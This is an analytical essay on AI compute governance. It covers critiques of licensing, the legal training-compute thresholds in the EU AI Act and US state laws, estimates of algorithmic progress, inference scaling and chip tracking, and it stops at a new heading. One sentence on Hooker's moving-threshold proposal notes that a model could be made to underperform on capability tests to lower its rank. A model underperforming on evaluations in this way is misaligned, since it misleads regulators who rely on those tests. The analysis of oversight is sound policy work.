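*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) argued that people with bad intentions would not apply for a licence, so a government would have to monitor data centres to catch them, and that this would get harder every year. Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of training a model with given abilities, and the necessary know-how was already widespread. To keep control of those abilities, a regulator would have to monitor smaller and smaller users and secure unprecedented cooperation from other countries.

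Suppose, as Heim did in his 2023 interview, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ten years later, about 31 of the same chips, housed in four servers, could train an equally capable model in the same time. A regulator could know every owner of 32,000 chips, but would find it much harder to identify every owner of 31, because so few chips could be kept in an ordinary office.

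Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the time. Its developers trained it on 384 A100s in two months. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed only about 6 × 10²³ operations in that time, less than a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Falcon is therefore good evidence that governments could not control useful models, though it is weak evidence about whether they could control the largest ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that a licence for only the most powerful models might be more feasible. They still thought that enforcing it would take "extraordinary powers" unless every capable developer complied, and that it would gain "a few years of time" at most.

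Heim and Sastry and colleagues also expected only a delay, but they disagreed with the critics about its value. A three-year delay could be very valuable if software companies used it to repair the flaws that a new model could exploit. Without any preparation, it would only postpone the harm while still imposing the costs of regulation.

### Can a rule be both unenforceable and stifling?

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. When thousands of apps depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If employers all screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person. The companies behind the models would decide what people could say to a chatbot, and their chatbots might shift opinion on a huge scale. They would also gain influence over regulators, and could dismiss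 their critics as uninformed outsiders.

A licensing law could be unenforceable against some developers and still stifle competition, because not everyone is equally willing and able to break it. A start-up with investors, customers and a registered office cannot ignore the law, while a criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency can. The law could therefore keep the start-up out of the market and miss the people it was meant to stop. Some supporters of licensing replied that the critics' two objections were contradictory, because a rule that nobody can enforce cannot stifle competition, but that would follow only if everyone could and would break the rule equally.

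Radio regulation shows that licensing can protect established companies without preventing unlicensed use. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Tom Wheeler, who chaired it from 2013 to 2017, wrote in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that these licences had shut out competitors and enriched the companies that held them. He added that the industry had persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of the public duties that came with a broadcasting licence. Pirate stations still broadcast without permission. One that the FCC closed consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

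However, Wheeler's example also shows what imperfect enforcement can achieve. FCC staff drove around with direction-finding equipment to locate pirate stations, which never had the power or reach of licensed ones. A regulator that misses a few small training runs might still prevent secret runs on 30,000 chips. The comparison fails when a small model can do great harm. Unlike a weak transmitter, which disturbs one neighbourhood, a specialised biological model trained on a few dozen chips might help someone start an epidemic.

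A rule that only the law-abiding follow still covers the right people if the main danger is a careless mistake at a leading company. Against a deliberate attack, though, a licence may do little more than slow down the companies that could build defences. Both criticisms can also apply to the same rule in turn, since it might protect established companies while training is expensive, then stop restraining everyone else as costs fall.

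### Who gets the full model

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build neural networks, made the most ambitious argument about power. His essay began as a critical review of "Frontier AI Regulation", a July 2023 paper led by Markus Anderljung that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Yonadav Shavit, a co-author of the paper, helped Howard strengthen his criticism.

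Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can make safe for every use. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their advantage grows with each generation.

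Howard then argued that if full access to the model became the most valuable thing in the world, some ambitious people would spend about $100 million to train their own, a sum that hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. Others would steal the weights, bribe an employee, or seek a senior post at an AI company or the agency that regulated it. The licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He thought these rules would be an unnecessary nuisance if AI turned out to be less powerful than people feared, and that the concentration of power could destroy society if AI turned out to be as powerful as supporters of regulation expected.

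He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and hold them liable for harm. Anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, governments should secure the printers, which he thought would be a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers. He also supported open models, so that experts everywhere could look for threats and work on defences.

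Howard's argument is hard to dismiss because it accepts the possibility of extremely powerful AI. His case that governments should ignore how companies develop models is weaker. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. But in his own scenario, insiders use a model they have never released to gain power over everyone else. A regulator that checked only public products might not know that the model existed.

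Open release would not fully close the gap either. Anyone could download the weights, but a company with 100,000 chips could run thousands of times as many copies as a university with a few dozen. Howard worried that an elite might come to own most of the world's compute, and sharing models does little to prevent that.

Howard also thought limits on training compute were impossible to enforce, because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet. He cited Folding@Home, in which people lend their computers to medical research. In 2023 this was far from practical for the largest models. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would fill the memory of 34 high-end gaming cards. Sending one full set of updates over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take 18 hours, and training requires many thousands of updates. However, developers can reduce the data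 exchanged, and Sastry and colleagues accepted that training on gaming cards is physically possible.

Howard believed that governments would have to watch every computer in the world to be certain of compliance. Sastry and colleagues did not aim for certainty, and wrote that governments might have to rely more on other policies if gaming cards became good enough for advanced AI work.

### Concentration as the problem

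Researchers on compute governance valued the concentrated supply chain because it left regulators with few companies to deal with. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute treated this concentration as the main problem. A few companies controlled the chips, the factories and the cloud, so they could decide who built AI, what kind they built and who profited.

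Vipra and Myers West described how money and chips moved between Nvidia, cloud companies and AI developers. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. Google owned about 10% of Anthropic, and Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in it. Nvidia had invested $100 million in CoreWeave, a small cloud company, and given it early access to H100s. CoreWeave then borrowed $2.3 billion with its chips as security. AI start-ups worried that the large cloud companies they rented computing power from would launch competing products.

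They wanted competition authorities to consider breaking some of these links:

- Cloud companies would no longer design their own chips or develop their own AI models.
- Nvidia would have to separate its chips from its CUDA software, or make the software work with other companies' chips.
- Companies that control essential computing infrastructure would have to treat all customers equally, as common carriers such as telephone companies do.

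They also called for early action against mergers. In 2022, opposition from the US Federal Trade Commission had helped stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm.

The AI Now Institute was wary of the many people who had begun to see compute as a way to achieve their own goals. It accused some supporters of export controls of focusing on existential risk and ignoring more immediate harms. It also cited Mustafa Suleyman, who had called for chips to be sold only to companies that could show they would use them safely and ethically. Suleyman ran Inflection AI, which had Nvidia as an investor and already had H100s. Nvidia was the dominant chip supplier, so if it had to judge its customers' conduct, it would help decide which companies could compete with those it had invested in.

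AI Now's remedies would not necessarily weaken compute governance, though. If Google's cloud business were split from its AI laboratory, ASML would still be the only supplier of EUV machines and TSMC would still be the main manufacturer of AI chips. Customer checks do not cover companies that train on their own chips, a problem that Egan and Heim could not solve under existing law. The split would help with this by making Google's AI laboratory a cloud customer like any other. Opening CUDA to rival chips is more likely to make oversight harder, because regulators would have more suppliers to track if new chip designers succeeded.

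Breaking up companies may not be enough to keep the market competitive. Vipra and Korinek (2023) found in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the market more cheaply than several. If so, one developer might come to dominate even after a break-up, and a duty to treat customers equally would be more useful.

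Other groups also saw competition policy as the answer. In October 2023 Myers West (2023) told an international meeting of competition authorities that no issue in AI was more important than the concentration of power. A month later the Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) called for strict competition policy to stop a few large technology companies from controlling AI.

These groups have good evidence that concentration does not depend on licensing. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and none of them needed a US licence to train a model. A licensing requirement could still increase concentration, but most of it would remain if the requirement were rejected.

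### Doubts within the programme

Researchers had already raised many of these objections themselves. In the 2021 list, Anderljung and Carlier warned that closer monitoring of computing could threaten privacy and that too much regulation could slow AI development in the countries that adopted it. Cloud companies might resent early demands and resist later, more important ones. Anderljung suggested starting with a few clear cases of misuse and extending the rules as people came to see the need for them.

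He also named three situations in which good compute governance would probably not be enough: great harm might be possible with small amounts of compute, people might spread their computing too widely for anyone to trace, or most of the harm might come from governments with their own supply of compute. Later researchers worked hard on the first two problems. The third is more awkward because compute governance usually relies on governments to make and enforce the rules.

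Sastry and colleagues took up these risks in 2024, citing Howard on both privacy and power. People now do much of their work, shopping, reading and medical care through computers, so records of computing can reveal a lot about them. A system for switching off chips remotely could fall into the hands of hackers. An official with power over compute could use it to suppress dissent, and a company could lobby that official to block its rivals. They called compute governance "a double-edged sword" and proposed five guardrails:

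- leave out small-scale AI computing and chips that are not for AI;
- use technology that protects privacy, such as a system that tells the regulator only whether a computation followed the rules;
- control compute only where prevention is justified, because the harm would be too great for anyone to compensate afterwards;
- review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year;
- write legal safeguards into the rules, including public comment, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and independent inspectors.

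The exemption for small users is a convincing answer to most fears about personal privacy. Sastry and colleagues estimated that AI chips for data centres made up about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. A rule limited to large clusters of these chips would not apply to anyone's laptop or phone. It could still affect people's privacy indirectly if officials demanded to know what a cloud company's largest customers were doing with their users' data.

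The exemption does much less to answer Howard's argument about power. He was worried about who would control the most powerful models, which the rules would still cover. A small developer could experiment freely until it grew large enough to challenge the leading companies, and would then need approval from their regulator. Paperwork costs would matter little to a company that could afford a frontier training run, but a refusal could put it out of business. Howard's objection is therefore strong against licensing but much weaker against a duty to report, which gives officials information but no veto.

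Sastry and colleagues also considered requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, so that no single official or company could decide alone. But any of them could then block useful work, including work on safety. They would also need to know enough about the run to judge it, which would put the developer's secrets at risk.

### Officials and the guardrails

Legal safeguards protect people only if governments adopt them, and the United States often has not. The strongest compute controls in use rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lacks two of the safeguards that Sastry and colleagues wanted. The Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public first, and from the ordinary route by which companies challenge an agency's decisions in court. The export controls of October 2022 and the cloud rule of November 2026 both took effect before BIS had considered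 public comments.

Anderljung feared that officials would overuse their power over chips, and this fear soon proved justified. In June 2026, the Commerce Department went further and made Anthropic withdraw two AI models. This is close to what Howard feared, that a government would decide which company may offer the most powerful technology.

The episode also weakens the case for blaming compute governance, since officials could restrict the models without controlling any chips. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) notes that export controls have worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. This supports the original reason for governing hardware, which is that a government restricting AI through export law has a better chance of enforcing a rule about machines than one about files. But better enforcement also makes an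 unfair rule more harmful.

### The critics in 2026

The AI Now Institute has kept to its argument in a later report, *Artificial Power*, about how the AI boom consolidates the power of the largest technology companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their position further in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that such technologies can transform society, but object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent.

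Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, STABL, to study how society can adapt to advanced AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. In 2023, Howard had advised governments not to hurry, partly because of a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. Kapoor and colleagues share his doubts about restricting access to models, but they want institutions to start changing now.

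They favour a broad set of defences that goes beyond making models safe and keeping them from spreading. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these. Resilience would help in all three situations where Anderljung expected compute governance to fall short. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used a small model, thousands of scattered computers or a government data centre.

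In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan treated "a few years of time" as a sign of how little licensing could achieve. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". They objected to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and gave resistance to self-driving cars as an example. The 2026 view is closer to that of Sastry and colleagues, who also wanted society to use any delay to prepare, but it is not an endorsement of compute controls.

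The remaining disagreement is largely over priorities. Money spent on better backups or faster vaccine production is useful even if forecasts about AI are wrong, while a restriction on chips may lose much of its value as training gets cheaper. But new vaccine factories and safer hospital networks take years to build, and some harms are too severe to recover from. A duty to report large training runs could help these preparations by giving governments early warning.

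## Does advanced AI keep needing compute that a threshold can catch?

A rule based on training compute works only if dangerous models take more compute to train than harmless ones. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that such rules would soon fail because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Governments adopted the rules anyway, and researchers have since measured this decline much more carefully.

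### How compute thresholds entered law

Shahar Avin's 2021 idea that an organisation's duties should grow with its compute was still unpublished when Anderljung described it. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the first compute threshold to take effect, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

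Neither text justifies its number, as the computer scientist Sara Hooker complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler inferred the reasoning from the models each number would cover. No company had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ operations by July 2024, so the American order was aimed at future models that might have unexpected abilities. The European number covered the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. This fits the AI Act's concern with models that match or exceed "the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

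A compute threshold also spares developers who cannot afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million and one of 10²⁵ about $7 million. They assumed that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic. At 40% utilisation, the same price gives a higher figure:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.4) ≈ 69 million H100-hours, or about $125 million

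Both figures are far below the $500 million that follows from Sastry and colleagues' assumptions.

Under the AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can try to show that its model does not pose such risks. The Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law.

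President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the European threshold remains. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Act will not take full effect until 2028 (European Parliament Research, 2025, *AI Act*).

American states have kept the 10²⁶ figure. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The following year he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It places some duties on every developer that passes 10²⁶ operations, and further duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on those with annual revenue above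 $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue test. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026.

A revenue test exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties even when training becomes cheap, but it doesn't extend those duties to a small company that uses efficient methods to train a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

### Falcon and the 44-fold fall

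Kapoor and Narayanan based their prediction on two examples. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they noted that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The figure comes from an OpenAI study that counted operations, so it reflects better algorithms but not cheaper chips. A 44-fold fall over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year.

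Their other example was Falcon, trained on 384 A100s in 60 days. At 40% of the A100's peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the run would have taken:

384 × 60 × 86,400 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives almost the same result, 2.4 × 10²³ operations, for Falcon's 40 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Falcon therefore used about 1/400 of the compute that would have triggered reporting under the American order, and about 1/40 of the European threshold.

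Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a model like Falcon would cost less than $1 million to train. The training run took about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost $0.8 million at the lowest Amazon price they cited and $2.3 million at the highest. Thousands of organisations could afford even the higher amount.

### Old abilities and new ones

Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and that some ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The time until it takes only 10²⁴ is:

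ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

A developer could then build a model with today's best abilities using a hundredth of the threshold compute. But if frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year from the same starting point, the largest run would by then take about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would still cover new frontier models by a wide margin, but it would miss new models that only matched today's best.

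The critics therefore claim both that old abilities spread to developers with little compute and that a compute threshold soon stops being useful. The second claim is true only if the newest abilities also stop needing large training runs. A government that wants early warning of new dangers can accept the first claim and keep its threshold. But if the first claim is true, a threshold will not keep an existing ability out of most people's hands.

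### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A single benchmark rarely works for long, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model and benchmark on one scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

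They then related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps when the training method stays the same, and b measures the quality of the method. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained with one method. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability:

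e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This sixfold estimate is very uncertain. The first two generations of Llama gave estimates of fourfold and fivefold, but Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges this. It finds that runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained just 20-fold, whereas an earlier estimate put the improvement at 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. At 2023 compute levels, the move from an older network design to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from balancing model size and training data better, as Chinchilla did. Progress of this kind comes in occasional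 jumps, so a smooth annual rate is a poor guide to the gains in any particular year.

| Yearly fall in compute | Evidence | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 8.5 years |
| 2.7-fold | Earlier estimate for language models | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | Ho and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 only | 1.5 years |

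Developers who follow the leaders may save even more compute. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the compute needed to match existing abilities falls much faster than the usual estimate of threefold a year. The fall was still 16- to 26-fold a year in three of its capability ranges when the models most likely to distort the result were excluded. The analysis leaves out private models whose compute nobody can estimate well.

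On this evidence, Kapoor and Narayanan were right about abilities AI systems already had, and the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell faster than the 44-fold figure implied.

### DeepSeek and distillation

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the best-known example. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, was the base for R1, the reasoning model that brought it worldwide attention a month later. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion act on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

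6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about a tenth of the compute used for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3.1 405B, as Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also notes. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the Llama model on most benchmarks. Yet V3 falls below the European threshold of 10²⁵ by a factor of three, while the Llama model exceeds it.

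DeepSeek-V3's efficiency was impressive but close to the trend. Epoch AI estimates that development costs normally fall about threefold a year. Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3, but Meta had chosen not to use a mixture of experts, to keep training simple at a large scale, so it was not the most efficient model of its time.

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate answers generated by a large one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help to teach reasoning to small models that other companies had already trained. This kind of further training often takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

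The AI Act's introductory text says that developers should count the compute used for further training and for generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training, because further training was then a small part of the total and many companies might repeat it on the same model. Their advice is weaker now because developers use much more compute for reinforcement learning, which a pre-training count would leave out. California's law includes reinforcement learning in its total.

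Distillation still requires someone to train a large model first. It spreads abilities quickly, but that does not mean a small developer could have created them first. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier, but the companies that trained those models had far more than one card.

### A falling price

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a larger figure. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gave an example from a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched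 that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold over that period.

These figures measure the cost of using a finished model, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training compute. Chips improve, companies cut their profit margins, and engineers find better ways to serve many customers at once. A developer may also spend extra on training to make a small model that is cheap to run, so the price of an answer falls while the training run gets larger.

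*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes and found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. The 13-fold figure measures a fall in price rather than in training compute, so it can't be used in the earlier example to conclude that 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 10²⁴ in 1.8 years.

### Do the newest models still use the most compute?

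The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same figure as Epoch AI for growth in frontier training compute, fivefold a year. If this continued until 2030, the largest runs would use about 3,000 times as much compute as those of early 2026. Leading companies are still increasing their budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that paid for answering customers' questions, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

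Ho and colleagues' figures suggest how much the extra compute achieved. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Fivefold growth in compute accounts for about half of that:

from compute: 0.168 × ln(5) ≈ 0.27 a year

from better methods: about 0.30 a year

A developer that stopped enlarging its training runs would therefore still improve, but at roughly half the speed of its rivals.

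In 2024 Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had always been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear there first. The next two years brought exceptions. OpenAI described GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as its largest model yet. On Ho and colleagues' scale it scores 2.09, below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a much smaller model released the previous September. GPT-5 scores 2.65, although Epoch AI estimated that it was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

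These exceptions show that the model with the most training compute is not always the most capable, but not that a small developer can reach the frontier. OpenAI built all three models, and most leading models from a company with its resources would still exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Compute spent on answers

The o1 models did so well because OpenAI had trained them to reason at length before answering. A developer can also have a model try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. The compute used to generate answers doesn't count towards a training threshold, so a model below the threshold might perform as well as one above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a threat to the whole approach.

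Take a model with 70 billion parameters that makes 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long:

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 1,000 × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One H100 at 40% utilisation could do this in about an hour, which a criminal with one important question could easily afford. A company answering a million such questions a day would need about 40,000 H100s. Heavy use of inference is therefore visible when it serves large numbers of people or AI agents, but not when one person uses it for a single harmful purpose.

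*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that performance often levels off as inference compute increases, so giving a model like GPT-4 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. Researchers have to develop ways to sustain the gains, and at least one published result shows gains continuing over a 10,000-fold increase. Adding inference to the legal threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. A second, lower threshold for training compute might be more practical.

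Heim and Koessler had anticipated part of the problem. They cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for later techniques. They doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. The score of o1-mini suggests they were too confident. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, GPT-4 would have needed about 28 times its training compute to match that score, although some of the difference came from other improvements over 18 months.

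### Sara Hooker's critique

In July 2024, Hooker made the most detailed case against compute thresholds, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence concerned small models. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, a larger successor to the model that Kapoor and Narayanan had cited.

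Comparing parameter counts exaggerates this contrast. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon 180B's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, its training took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon's (7.2 × 10²³ FLOP against 3.8 × 10²⁴). Better data and methods still explain a lot, but Meta also used far more compute per parameter. Both models were well below the legal thresholds.

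Hooker's criticism of how laws count operations is more damaging. A product may combine several models, each below the threshold, or use AI agents that work together. Developers may continue training a model that someone else released, without knowing how much compute went into it. She also asked how to count operations in a mixture-of-experts model. For DeepSeek V3, counting only the parameters that act on each token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting them all would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold. The smaller figure is correct because the chips performed only that many operations, but lawmakers should specify this.

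Developers had a simpler way to avoid the lower American threshold for biological models. The threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, so a developer could keep such data just below half of the total. At least one biological model had already exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, but it did not appear to pose a new kind of risk.

Hooker also argued that nobody can predict which abilities appear at a given amount of compute. Scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text, but performance on particular tasks can rise suddenly or follow no clear pattern. That makes it hard to defend 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations as the point where danger begins.

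Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk" but thought Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only identify which models deserve a closer look, and tests of those models' abilities would then determine what precautions their developers must take. They compared this with the EU's rules for online platforms, under which a platform with 45 million users must assess its risks, whether or not it has done any harm.

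This is a good defence of a duty to report or test, but a poor defence of a ban above a fixed compute threshold. It also leaves Hooker's worry about missed models largely unanswered. Later tests will clear the harmless models that a first filter includes, but nobody tests the dangerous models it misses.

She proposed replacing fixed thresholds with ones that move automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combined compute with tests of relevant abilities, and examine the top 5 to 10%. The European Union similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income. Such a rule would never become obsolete or end up covering every model, but a developer could not know before training whether its model would rank high enough to be examined. The developer could also make the model underperform on the tests to lower its rank. Compute is harder to fake, and a developer can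 calculate it before training begins.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also objects that thresholds encourage developers to find ways of using less compute. They probably do, but the effect is likely to be small. Compute is already so expensive that every developer wants to save it, and most use the savings to build a better model.

### Which way should a threshold move?

As algorithms improve, a regulator that wants to keep covering the same abilities has to lower its threshold. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 10²⁴ after 4.2 years. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a 10²⁴ run costs about $700,000 today. They also cite evidence that a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years, which would bring the cost down to about $175,000 by then. Many start-ups and university groups would have to report their runs,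 and the regulator would have to review those reports.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶, with the count above a fixed threshold growing faster each year. If the Commission's evaluation unit still had 36 people, the 165 models would amount to more than four per person.

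Raising the threshold would keep the work manageable. Heim and Koessler mention a rule that would always set it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, above the estimate for GPT-4. If the largest model's compute grew fivefold in a year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶. The rule suits a government that wants to examine the newest models, but it assumes that older abilities are harmless or that society has learned to cope with them.

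The AI Act requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more capable, while more efficient hardware only makes it cheaper to train, so that more developers can train one.

### Would a cap store up a sudden jump?

The laws in force mostly require developers to report and test their models. Some proposals would go further and forbid training runs above a certain size. Critics of such caps fear an "overhang", in which companies keep acquiring chips while the cap lasts, then use them all at once when it ends. Progress might then come too fast for researchers and governments to deal with its dangers.

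AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap leads to a sudden jump in progress only if two conditions hold. First, the cap must end suddenly or companies must find a way around it. Second, progress must be able to catch up with where it would have been without the cap. A cap that lasts, or that a government lifts gradually, causes no sudden jump.

Suppose that a government froze the largest training runs for two years while the compute available for them continued to grow fivefold a year. Companies could then train a model with 25 times as much compute on the day the freeze ended. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, this would add:

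0.168 × ln(25) ≈ 0.54 units of capability

That is about a year of normal progress at the frontier, or the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, in a single step. Better algorithms would still have improved the models trained during the freeze.

The actual jump in training compute after a freeze would probably be smaller. AI Impacts points out that each large run teaches companies how to carry out the next, so a run 25 times larger than any before it might go badly. Sales of new models also pay for chips and attract researchers, so companies would have less money and fewer staff after a freeze than if they had kept releasing models. But a reader of the AI Impacts post noted that a model like GPT-4 might take about 10,000 chips to train and only about eight to run. Chips that accumulated during a freeze could therefore run huge numbers of copies of existing models, which a limit on training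 would not prevent.

The chance that a cap ends suddenly depends on politics. A court might strike it down, a new government might repeal it, or news of a rival country's progress might cause alarm. AI Impacts therefore suggests a cap that rises gradually, or safety tests for large training runs instead of a cap.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that a panel of experts regularly revise the limits as algorithms improve. The panel would have to lower the limits to hold abilities steady. If a limit started at the size of the largest existing run and fell threefold a year, after two years it would be 225 times below the largest run companies could otherwise have trained, compared with 25 times for a fixed limit. The falling limit would do more to restrain dangerous abilities while it lasted, but would leave room for a larger jump if it suddenly ended.

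## Can chips be tracked and kept from barred buyers?

A government that wants to limit or even measure training compute has to know who holds the chips. In 2023 BIS had no reliable record of where exported AI chips should be, so it could hardly notice when some went missing. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to a data centre. Any of them can divert it to a buyer or country barred from having it.

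### Routes into China

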